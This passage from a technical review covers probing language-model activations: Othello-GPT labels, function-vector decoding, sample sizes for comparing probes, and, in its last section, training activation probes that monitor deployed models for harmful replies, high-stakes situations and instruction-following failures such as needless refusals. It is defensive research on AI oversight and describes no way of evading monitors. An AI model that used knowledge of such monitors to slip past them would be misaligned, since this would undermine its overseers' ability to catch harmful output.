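is 1 in both black cases and −1 in both white ones. The MLP multiplies two signals that are each stored linearly, and a researcher who sees only its accuracy may take the multiplication for a feature of the model's own code.

If the label is the disc's owner instead of its colour, a linear probe needs only the first coordinate. The researcher could get the same result with the colour labels by training one probe on black's turns and another on white's, because p is constant within each set.

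### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made this change of labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using the model that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, so the labels for black and white discs swap after every move. Nanda had first reported the result in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The post explains that the model has to predict moves for both players. The rules are the same for each, so the model only needs to represent which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

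The table gives the accuracy of the probes at five of the eight layers, numbered as in the paper.

| Probe and labels | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white (%) | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| MLP, black or white (%) | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine or yours (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe was more accurate than the MLP had been with the old ones. The model's weights and the form of the linear probe were the same as before, so the earlier failure was due to the labels, not to missing information.

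The last row probably starts one layer later than the other two. Layer 0 is the model's input, which describes only the latest move. The paper reports elsewhere that a probe there could tell empty from occupied squares only 76.8 per cent of the time, so it could hardly have been right 90.9 per cent of the time with three labels. Even if we shift the row by one layer, the linear probe with the new labels still beats the MLP at every layer, by between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

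Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the new result. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training, although the probes converged after about 100,000 samples, and they tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. They also used the probe's directions to change the model's moves. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. Compared with the legal moves, the predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors per position, down from 2.72 with no change to the activations. The more complicated adjustment through the MLP gave about the same result (0.12).

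Their untrained baseline is less useful. The linear probe on a randomly initialised network scored between 34 and 37 per cent, well below the roughly 53 per cent from always answering "empty". A properly trained probe should at least match a constant answer, so something was probably wrong with the training or the scoring. The baseline in *Emergent World Representations* gives indirect evidence that an untrained network does not make "mine" and "yours" easy to read. If it did, the MLP could probably have combined them with the move number to recover the colours, and its error rate would have been far below 25 per cent.

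*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) supports the main result. Its linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 90.8 to 99.5 per cent accurate, depending on the layer. Linear probes also worked on an Othello model with only one layer.

The 512 numbers could have included absolute colour as a separate direction, and a linear probe would then have found it. The probe's low score with the old labels suggests that the model never computes absolute colour in that form. The model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves, provide further evidence. Some of them read only every second move, which is a way to collect one player's moves without knowing that player's colour.

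Nanda and colleagues describe the choice of black and white as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. They add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity the researcher considers natural. If a model stored the squared distance between two objects, a researcher probing for the distance would find the representation nonlinear, but one probing for the squared distance would find it linear. Since gravitational force depends on the squared distance, a model that predicts the force might well use the square.

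A researcher who tries many labellings may find one that does well on a small test set by luck. The Othello result avoids this problem because a simple rule determines the labels for every position without using the activations, and the gain of more than 20 points appeared on 1,000 new games.

### When a larger probe appears to find the answer

Another response to a failed linear probe is to try one with more capacity, which is consistent with the argument for using the most accurate probe. Nadaf (2026) did this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a study of function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour, on six models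 with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

For each of the 72 model-task pairs, Nadaf checked whether the answer could be read from the model's activations on prompts without examples. The first method, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to activations from an earlier layer and needs no training. A pair counted as readable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at least 10 per cent of the time. With the logit lens, 61 pairs were readable, and one more became readable when the activations were rescaled and shifted beforehand.

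Nadaf then trained MLPs with 1,024 hidden units and one output for every token in the model's vocabulary. An MLP passed if it ranked the correct token in its top ten at least 10 per cent of the time and beat a control probe by at least 5 points. Five more pairs passed, and five remained unreadable. The table gives the share of test examples with the correct token in the top ten for a selection of pairs.

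| Model and task | Logit lens (%) | MLP (%) | MLP, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned: first letter of a word | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base: capital of a country | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base: colour of an object | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned: colour of an object | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned: plural of a noun | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

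On the colour task, the MLPs scored between 82 and 88 per cent across the six models. With random labels they scored between 88 and 99 per cent, so Nadaf rejected all six results. Without this control, the scores on the three models where the logit lens had failed would have looked like a discovery.

The control gives each input, such as "banana", a random label from the task's label set and keeps that label across all eight wordings of the prompt. However, Nadaf splits the data by input, so no test input appears in the training set in any wording. A control probe therefore can't score well by memorising inputs, as it could by memorising words in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. Its score measures only how often a probe succeeds by listing common answers.

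This was enough to expose the problem with the colour task, which has only about eight labels. A probe that lists all of them in its top ten is right for every object, whatever the activations contain. The most frequent score for the real labels, 88.2 per cent, equals 15 out of 17, and 17 is a fifth of the task's 85 objects. A likely reason for the two misses is that their colours did not occur in the training set. Random labels are spread more evenly, so fewer of them would be missing from the training set, which may be why the control scored higher. Nadaf could have found the same problem without a control probe, by scoring a baseline that always lists the ten most common training labels.

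That simpler baseline would also be a stricter test of the MLP's apparent successes. Some first letters are much more common than others, so a fixed list of ten letters is right more often for real words than for letters drawn evenly at random. This difference can account for part of an MLP's lead over the control. It is unlikely to explain the 91.2 per cent on Gemma, but it could matter for smaller leads. The MLP's weakest success is the capital task on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where it scored 11.8 per cent and the control scored 0.7. The test set has only 18 of the 90 countries, so the MLP's score amounts to about two countries.

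### Why the larger probe also missed readable answers

The MLP failed Nadaf's test on 41 of the 61 pairs that the logit lens could read, so it was not simply a stronger version of the logit lens. The clearest example is the plural task on Gemma, where the logit lens ranked the correct token in its top ten 90 per cent of the time and the MLP never did.

The likely cause is the split between training and test data. Almost every noun has its own plural, so the correct answer for a test noun never occurs as a label in training. Cross-entropy training lowers the score of every incorrect token, so the MLP learns to rank the unseen plurals low. The logit lens avoids this problem because its output weights come from the model's training on a huge amount of text.

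The MLP also had very little data for its size. On a Llama model, with 4,096-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it had about 135 million weights. For the capital task, Nadaf trained it on 576 vectors, from 72 countries in eight wordings each. Across the study, 591 probes got at least 95 per cent of their training examples right by the top-ten measure, and 426 of them scored below 10 per cent on the test set.

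Nadaf writes that a stronger decoder can only recover more. This is true of the best possible probe in a larger family, but a probe trained on a few hundred vectors can recover less. The 41 failures also weaken Nadaf's conclusion that the five pairs no method could read lack decodable information. The probe missed 41 of the 61 answers known to be readable, so a miss on one of the five pairs raises the odds that its answer is absent by a factor of at most 61/41, or about 1.5, if the five are otherwise like the 61.

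Three of the five pairs are colour tasks, on which the test could not have detected the information. If two of the 17 test objects had colours missing from the training set, even a probe that correctly identified the colour of every other object would have scored 88.2 per cent, the same as one that did not use the activations. Scoring only the first choice would have distinguished these two probes. In the base version of Gemma, the logit lens ranked the right colour in its top ten 72.9 per cent of the time, yet the MLP failed there too.

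Nadaf took the activations from prompts without examples, on which the base Llama model gave the right colour only 3 per cent of the time. The model may not have computed the colour before the function vector was added, so a failure to decode it from these activations would be weak evidence about how the vector works.

### What a null result shows

A null result applies to the probe family, the labels and the amount of data that produced it. The Othello probes had plenty of data, so the linear probes' failure was good evidence that no linear probe could read absolute colour well. But the researchers had tried only one way of labelling the discs, so the failure was not evidence against a linear representation of the board. Nadaf's MLP could represent far more complicated rules than a linear probe, but its failures are weaker evidence about the models because it had so few examples of each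 answer.

Researchers can test how informative a null result is by running the same probe on a property they already know is readable from the same vectors. In the Othello model, whether a square is occupied is such a property. The linear probes found it, so their failure with colour was specific to colour. In the function-vector study, the 61 pairs that the logit lens could read provide the same check. The MLP failed on most of them, which shows that its null results were poor evidence that information was absent.

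Even the successful Othello probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. In many late positions, the model predicts correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may not need the whole board by then, or may have trouble computing it. A single set of directions may also not fit early and late positions equally well. Researchers could test this by training probes only on late positions. If these were no more accurate, the researchers could rule out a mismatch between early and late directions, but not a nonlinear code or a different labelling that suits the endgame better.

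## How many examples a comparison between two probes needs

The datasets in common probing suites range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to calculate how many examples a researcher needs to tell two probes apart. The number of training examples affects how much each probe overfits or underfits, while the number of test examples limits how precisely a researcher can compare them.

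### The standard error of a probe's accuracy

If a probe has a true accuracy of p and the researcher tests it on M independent items, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / M)

An accuracy of 90 per cent on 200 items has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 86 to 94 per cent. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2 per cent on a development set of 40,117 words, which gives a standard error of 0.08 points. The real uncertainty there is somewhat larger, because words from the same sentence are not independent.

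A small standard error does not show that the probe had enough training data. When Zhang and Bowman cut the training data to 1 per cent, the accuracy of a probe on their untrained network fell from 93.7 to 74.5 per cent. A larger test set would have made the 74.5 estimate more precise but would not have brought it closer to 93.7. Well-fitted probes can also be ranked wrongly if they are tested on too few items. If two probes were well fitted on 100,000 examples each and had true accuracies of 90 and 92 per cent, the worse one would score higher about a quarter of the time when each was tested on its own 200 items.

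Retraining a probe with a new random seed can also change its accuracy, and measuring this variation requires repeated training runs. In Voita and Titov's experiment, a new seed changed the accuracy on ELMo's first layer by 0.1 points on the same test set, which is more than the standard error of 0.08.

### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers often probe every layer of a model and report the highest score. That score tends to overstate the layer's true accuracy, because chance errors help determine which layer scores highest. Suppose a model has 24 layers and a probe on each has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. If the errors in the measured accuracies are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.95 standard errors above zero. With 200 test items, the best layer would therefore score about 94 per cent. With 40,117 items and a true accuracy of 97.2 per cent,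 picking the best layer adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

The errors are correlated in practice, because the same items tend to be hard at every layer. If the correlation between layers were 0.75, the excess on 200 items would be about 2 points instead of 4. The bias also favours deeper models. With independent errors and 200 items, the best of 48 equally good layers would score about 1.3 points higher than the best of 12.

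A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on the development set and computing the test score for that layer only. If she has too few examples for a separate development set, she can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search. With 48 balanced prompts, a probe at chance has a standard error of 7.2 points, so the best of 24 independent layers would score about 64 per cent on average. She has to compare the best real score with this figure, not with 50 per cent.

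### McNemar's test and its power

Testing both probes on the same items makes a comparison more precise, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one probe is right. If probe A alone is right on a items and probe B alone on b, the statistic is

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Suppose A gets 180 of 200 items right and B gets 172. If A alone is right on 10 items and B alone on 2, χ² is 64/12 = 5.3, which is significant. If the counts are 18 and 10, the accuracies are the same, but χ² is only 64/28 = 2.3. The formula in Zhu and colleagues' preprint uses proportions instead of counts, so its result, which can't exceed 1, must be multiplied by the number of test items.

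The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. For McNemar's test, this requires approximately

M = 7.85 × d / g²

where g is the true gap in accuracy and d is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right. The values of d in the table are only illustrative.

| True gap (points) | Items on which one probe is right (%) | Test items for 80% power |
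|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | about 200 |
| 3 | 15 | about 1,300 |
| 1 | 10 | about 7,900 |
| 0.1 | 2 | about 157,000 |

The last row resembles Hewitt and Liang's comparison of linear and MLP probes on parts of speech, where the gap was 0.1 points. If the two probes differed on 2 per cent of the words, a test on 40,117 words would detect that gap only about 30 per cent of the time.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn that low power also makes significant differences look larger than they are, because only an unusually large measured gap can reach significance in a small sample. A researcher who uses a significant gap from a small pilot study to choose the size of a dataset will therefore tend to make the dataset too small.

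### From a pilot study to a recommended training size

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe can predict verb tense more accurately from BERT or from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. In Zhu and colleagues' procedure, she collects a small pilot dataset, trains one probe on each representation and measures the gap between their accuracies. If the gap is only about half a percentage point, she repeats the pilot on other samples, or splits the data into six portions and rotates them among the training, development and test sets. If the accuracies still don't clearly differ, Zhu and colleagues advise her to conclude that there may be no difference.

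If there is a gap, she looks for a training size at which each probe would almost certainly be within g/2 of the best accuracy that any probe of its form could reach. The order of the two probes should then stay the same with more data. To find this size, Zhu and colleagues use a textbook bound for a finite set of F classifiers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy lost by training on n examples is at most

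√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

The bound allows for the possibility that some probe does well on the training data by luck. For any single probe, a large lucky error becomes exponentially less likely as n grows. But training chooses among F probes, and the chance that at least one of them is lucky can be up to F times as large. Setting the bound equal to g/2 gives

n = 8 ln(2F/δ) / g²

Halving the gap quadruples the recommended training size. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy also quadruples it, because errors on the real and control tasks add up and double the bound. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸ and add a development set and a test set, each a quarter the size of the training set. They estimate power using a method from Card and colleagues, repeatedly sampling test items and counting how often McNemar's test is significant.

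### Results on sentence tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested the procedure on four tasks from SentEval, a suite of sentence classification tasks. The probes predicted the tense of a sentence, whether two of its words had been swapped, whether two clauses had been swapped, and which of six length ranges it fell into. The sentence vectors came from multilingual BERT and SBERT (a variant of BERT trained to give similar sentences similar vectors), from averaged GloVe vectors (300 dimensions), and from InferSent (4,096 dimensions). The probes were logistic regressions and MLPs with 20 hidden units.

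The training sets had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 examples per class, although the sentence-length task had too few examples for the largest size. For a task with two classes, this means 256 to 65,536 training examples and 64 to 16,384 test items. The researchers trained each probe with five random seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest gaps and recommendations across the sample sizes. "Damaged BERT" is a copy of BERT they trained for 200 steps on scrambled text.

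| Task and comparison | Gap (points) | Recommended training examples | Test items at which power was sufficient (training examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words: BERT and damaged BERT | 8.8–14.9 | 17,331–49,647 | 256 (1,024) |
| Tense: BERT and GloVe | 0.9–4.9 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 4,096 (16,384) |
| Sentence length, BERT: logistic and MLP | 2.5–4.9 | 40,001–148,437 | 3,072 (12,288) |
| Swapped words, BERT: logistic and MLP | 0.7–2.2 | 801,472–7,757,460 | not reached at 16,384 (65,536) |

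The recommendations in the third row match the formula only if the bound equals the whole gap. If the bound were half the gap, as in the other rows, they would be about four times as large.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the vectors and compared probes on the noisy and original versions. With GloVe vectors on the tense task, 1,024 test items were enough to detect noise with a variance of 0.1, but detecting a variance of 0.03 took up to 16,384.

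### An error in the number of possible probes

The bound depends on F, the number of different probes that training could produce. The preprint assumes that each of a logistic probe's D + 1 parameters is a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values, and gives the total as 2³² × (D + 1). But the parameters vary independently, so the numbers of values should be multiplied together. Two parameters with four possible values each have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, not 4 × 2 = 8. The correct count is therefore

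F = 2^(32(D + 1))

For InferSent's 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 training examples, the preprint's count gives a bound of 0.039, or about 4 points of accuracy. The corrected count gives 1.67. Two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1, so the corrected bound doesn't limit how much accuracy is lost from too little training data.

The recommended training sizes have the same problem. With the corrected count, they become about 356 times as large for BERT's 768 dimensions. The smallest recommendation in the table rises from 17,331 examples to about 6.2 million, roughly 50 times the number of sentences in the whole SentEval task.

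The bound remains too loose to be useful even with a better way of counting classifiers. A linear probe's weights are continuous, so the number of possible classifiers is infinite and has to be replaced with another quantity, as Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) explain in their lecture notes. The usual replacement is the number of different labellings that the probe can produce on n points, which Cover's formula gives for a linear probe. With a bound of this kind from lecture slides by the Austrian research institute ISTA (2018), the limit for InferSent and 65,536 examples is still about 0.70, and lowering it to 0.05 would take more than 30 million examples.

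These bounds are so loose because they must hold for any data and for whichever probe training selects. Limiting the size of the weights, which has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, allows bounds that do not depend on the number of weights, such as the one in *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression* (Nakakita, 2024). Zhu and colleagues' bound does not use such a limit, so it gives the same training size for a heavily penalised probe as for an unpenalised one.

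### What the power measurements support

Zhu and colleagues measured power from the predictions of trained probes, so the error in F does not affect their estimates. Their results also fit the formula for McNemar's test. If the tense probes on BERT and GloVe differed by 3.2 points and exactly one of them was right on 15 per cent of items, the formula would require about 1,150 test items. In the experiment, 1,024 were too few and 4,096 were enough.

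But these measurements are a weak test of the recommendations. Zhu and colleagues found sufficient power at every recommended size they could check, but for the first two comparisons in the table, the recommendations were about 10 to 280 times the training size at which power was already sufficient. A rule that always recommended ten million examples would also have passed this check. The training and test sets also grew together, in a ratio of four to one, so it is unclear from these experiments whether power increased because the probes were better trained or because their scores were more precise. Fixing one size while varying the other would separate the two effects.

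The comparison in the last row shows that power depends on more than test size. Zhu and colleagues concluded that they could not distinguish the logistic probe from the MLP on swapped words. Yet the average gap they measured was 1.3 points on 16,384 test items, or 213 items. If that gap were the same in every run, and exactly one probe were right on 20 per cent of the items, χ² would be about 14, far above 3.84. The gap therefore probably varied between seeds. One run in five that scored 6.5 points too low would be enough to produce the average gap. Zhu and colleagues mention failed runs and local minima as a source of instability elsewhere in their results. Solving this problem would take more training runs rather than more test items.

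### Rankings that change as training data grow

The gap in probe performance between two representations can depend on the amount of training data. For probes predicting sentence length, the gap between BERT and InferSent grew from 6.5 points with 768 training examples to 19.6 with 49,152. A gap can also change sign, in which case even a perfectly measured comparison at one training size gives the wrong ranking for another.

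Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, therefore plot L(n), a probe's expected loss on new data after training on n examples. They call this learning curve the loss-data curve and show that several existing measures can be read from it. Validation loss is the curve's height at one value of n. The height the curve approaches with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe determines the mutual information. The area under the curve up to n is the length of the online code for n labels.

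All these measures except mutual information depend on n. Whitney and colleagues propose two others, for which the researcher chooses a target loss ε instead. The ε sample complexity is the smallest n at which L(n) is at most ε. The surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target, or

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Consider two representations whose curves, in bits, are

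A: L(n) = 0.30 + 1/n
B: L(n) = 0.10 + 5/n

A probe needs few examples to learn from representation A, but A lacks some of the information about the label. Representation B contains more of that information, but a probe needs more examples to learn it. The curves cross at n = 20 examples, where 4/n = 0.20.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after 10 examples | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loss after 100 examples | 0.31 | 0.15 |
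| Online code for 100 labels (bits) | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Online code for 1,000 labels (bits) | 307 | 137 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.4 | 10 | 17 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.2 | never reached | 50 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.4 (bits) | 1.9 | 12.1 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.2 (bits) | unlimited | 17.5 |

After 100 examples, a probe on B has less than half the loss of a probe on A, but the online code is still slightly shorter for A. The code length includes the loss from every early mistake, so the ranking by code length doesn't change until there are 105 labels, five times as many as the ranking by loss needs.

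Whitney and colleagues give a more extreme example. The label is whether the number of ones among certain bits of a d-bit string is odd (their parity). One representation is the label itself, flipped with a probability of, say, 10 per cent. A probe on it can reach 90 per cent accuracy with very few examples but can never exceed that. The other representation is the original string. It is nearly useless with far fewer than d examples, but with d linearly independent examples, a probe can solve a system of equations and predict every label correctly. For 20 bits, 30 random examples are enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The example requires a probe that can solve such equations, which a linear probe cannot do.

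### Crossings on handwritten digits and ELMo

Whitney and colleagues also found crossings in real data. They trained MLP probes with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify photographs, the raw pixels, and eight numbers from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The table gives the loss and the length of the online code in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

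| Representation | 60 examples: loss / code | 31,936 examples: loss / code | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 / 123 | 0.05 / 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 / 147 | 0.10 / 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Eight compressed numbers | 0.70 / 94 | 0.13 / 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

The eight compressed numbers gave the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936. With so few inputs, a probe is less able to overfit a small training set, but the compression has probably removed details that help with difficult digits. As in the worked example, the ranking by code length changes later than the ranking by loss. At 31,936 examples, the pixels have a lower loss than the compressed numbers but still a slightly longer code.

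Overfitting to small training sets could exaggerate such a crossing. Every probe received the same number of training updates, so the probes with the smallest training sets saw each example most often. Whitney and colleagues tried early stopping on the smaller sets, but it made no difference. They do not report tuning a ridge penalty at each training set size, and such tuning might have helped the two larger representations more.

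For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues used Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task and probe. With 461 training examples, the online code was shortest on layer 0, at 885 nats compared with 1,009 on layer 1. With 474,838 examples, it was shortest on layer 1, at 52,649 nats compared with 92,403 on layer 0. Whitney and colleagues write that validation loss also chooses different representations at different sizes, but their ELMo figures do not support this. Layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes, although with 461 examples the difference is small (0.74 compared with 0.75 for layer 0). Only the order of the other two layers changes, with layer 0 having a lower loss than layer 2 at 461 examples and a higher one at 474,838.

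Layer 1 reached the target loss of 0.1 at 237,967 examples and layer 2 at 474,838. These are the first sizes tested at which each layer met the target, so layer 2 may not need exactly twice as much data. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target, and the method shows only that more data are needed. Validation loss and description length would still have ranked the layers at that size.

A comparison that fixes ε instead of n still depends on the value chosen. In the worked example, A needs fewer examples for a target of 0.4, while only B can reach 0.2. Whitney and colleagues suggest taking ε from the requirements of an application or, for research, from the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. A researcher who wants to know what a network represents may have no natural target, and she would then learn more from plotting both curves than from either number. Whitney and colleagues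 accept that validation accuracy may be a reasonable way to choose if she will only have one fixed dataset.

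## How much training data a monitoring probe needs

A developer who trains a probe to monitor a deployed language model can set a target score and ask how many labelled conversations the probe needs to reach it. Monitoring probes read the model's activations while people are using it and flag conversations for closer inspection, such as those with harmful or deceptive replies. The model has already computed the activations to reply, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one of its probes takes 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a separate language model with 8 billion parameters.

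Real examples of what a monitor should catch are scarce, so developers usually have another language model write the training conversations. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) concludes that about 80 conversations are nearly enough for some concepts, while others need several hundred. The study is a single-author preprint, and its sample counts exclude the labelled real conversations used to decide when to stop training.

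### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts and tested them on 14 sets of conversations.

| Concept | Positive examples | Test sets | Test conversations | Development conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Situations in which a lot is at risk | 4 | 4,408 | 1,908 |
| Harmful | Replies that could harm a person | 4 | 866 | 290 |
| Instruction-following | Replies that do what the user asked | 6 | 1,188 | 404 |

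Each test set contains a different kind of conversation. The four high-stakes sets contain chatbot conversations, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to an assistant that can use software tools. In the negative examples of the instruction-following sets, the assistant may refuse a harmless request, contradict a document the user supplied, or answer the previous question again.

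The main experiments used layer 32 of Google's Gemma-3-27B. The probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores, with more weight on the high ones. Checkervarty used a weight decay of 0.001 and trained for up to 200 passes through the data, with early stopping on the development conversations. With 5,376 dimensions and at most 590 training conversations, the training score doesn't indicate whether there are enough examples.

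Four language models wrote the training conversations from two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets and included instructions to write each kind in turn. At most training sizes, Checkervarty trained probes on eight random draws and averaged their AUROC over the concept's test sets. The next table shows the results for the detailed prompt, averaged over the four writing models.

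| Concept | 10 samples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Probes trained on conversations from the test sets, with cross-validation, reached about 0.98 on all three concepts. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect the concepts, and the lower scores in the table result from training on synthetic data.

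Checkervarty calls a curve saturated at the smallest training size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. The four high-stakes curves, one for each writing model, saturate at 110 to 170 samples. The harmful curves saturate at 110 to 350, although Checkervarty's text lists only three of the four in that range. For instruction-following, two curves saturate at 350 and two are still rising at 590. These saturation points are rough because the gain between neighbouring sizes has a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, about as large as the threshold. The drop in AUROC from cutting 590 samples to 80 is a steadier measure, and is at most 0.024 for high-stakes, 0.055 for harmful and 0.208 for instruction-following.

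More data did not always help. When the probe was trained on instruction-following examples that Llama-3.3-70B generated from the general prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 samples to 0.71 with 590. The probe was probably fitting quirks of Llama's examples, and more data from the same source can make that problem worse.

The order of concepts was the same on three smaller models, but the sizes were different. Probes for the "harmful" concept were still improving at 590 samples on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the range of 110 to 350 is specific to Gemma. On Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-following probes gained only 0.06 between 10 and 590 samples.

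### The half-gain size

To compare curves that level off at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC after n training samples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. At n = m the fraction equals one half, so m is the number of samples that brings half of the total gain. Checkervarty calls it the half-gain size.

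Suppose L is 0.5, U is 0.9, k is 1 and m is 22. The probe has an AUROC of 0.70 after 22 samples, but it needs 198 samples to get 90 per cent of the gain and reach 0.86. Whenever k = 1, getting 90 per cent of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size. The half-gain size is useful for comparing concepts, but a developer who collected only that many samples would stop far too early.

The median half-gain size was 22 samples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction-following, excluding curves with a total gain below 0.02. Of the 68 excluded curves, 49 were for instruction-following probes that never rose above chance, so the median of 164 applies only to instruction-following probes that learned something.

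Individual values are uncertain because each fit estimates four parameters from at most seven training sizes. For a third of the curves, the 95 per cent interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. If a curve is still rising at 590 samples, a higher final level with a larger m fits about as well as a lower final level with a smaller m.

Across 383 curves, the concept and the test set together account for 42 to 45 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of m. The writing model, the probed model and the prompt together account for less than 10 per cent. Checkervarty infers that how much data a probe needs depends on what it monitors, not on how the data are made. But most of the 42 to 45 per cent comes from differences between only three concepts. Within instruction-following, the writing model accounts for 22 to 25 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the test set does.

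In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrote five prompts for each of six test sets. The choice of prompt changed the AUROC at 590 samples by up to 0.23 on one test set. Among prompts that kept to the same kind of conversation, the half-gain size varied by a factor of only about 1.2. However, Claude had read both the test and development conversations before writing the prompts, so the AUROCs are probably too high.

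### Why some concepts need every kind of conversation

Instruction-following has six test sets and the other concepts have four, so an instruction-following probe might need more data simply because it has more kinds of conversation to learn. Checkervarty's coverage test examines this possibility. For each test set, it compares the learning curves of probes trained on

- conversations of the same kind as the test set,
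- the whole mixed set,
- the mixed set without that kind.

The ratio R is the half-gain size when training on the mixed set divided by the half-gain size when training only on the test set's own kind. If all kinds are equally useful for training, R is 1. If there are six equally common kinds and only the test set's own kind is useful, one mixed sample in six helps, so R is 6. Checkervarty ran the test on synthetic conversations and again on real ones from the development sets. The table gives medians, so R may not equal the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.

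| Concept and training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixed set | R | Gain kept without own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Harmful, synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% |
| Instruction-following, synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% |
| Instruction-following, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% |

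When the synthetic training conversations are all of the same kind as the test set, the half-gain size is 7 to 11 samples for every concept. When the training data is mixed, it is about ten times as large for instruction-following as for the other two concepts. Checkervarty attributes 79 per cent of this gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, to how poorly the different kinds of conversation cover one another. The share is 66 per cent with real samples.

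A developer gains little from adding more kinds of high-stakes conversation, because a probe trained on one kind already works well on the others. For instruction-following, however, the training data has to include each kind of failure. A probe trained only on real examples of needless refusals was near chance on the other instruction-following test sets. This makes sense, because learning to detect refusals does not help a probe detect replies that contradict a document.

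Shared vocabulary may be one reason high-stakes examples transfer so well. McKenzie and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words correctly labelled 88.9 per cent of their synthetic training data, with words such as "crisis" and "emergency" indicating high stakes. These words can appear in both medical reports and chatbot conversations. An unnecessary refusal and an answer to the wrong question have no comparable vocabulary in common.

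The synthetic results probably overstate R for instruction-following. The curves for the same kind of data as the test set level off at a median AUROC of 0.84, and the mixed curves at 0.97. If both start at 0.5, half the gain is 0.67 for the first and about 0.74 for the second, so R compares the sample sizes needed to reach two different scores. With real samples, both curves approach 1.00 and R is still 4.7, so the difference in levels does not fully explain the lack of coverage.

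On some test sets, R exceeds the number of kinds. It is 32 for the dialogues in which the assistant answers an earlier question again. If the other five kinds simply did not help, R would be about 6, so either training on them makes the probe worse or the estimate is too noisy to interpret. Checkervarty warns that the interval for a single R can span a factor of ten.

### Estimating the need in advance

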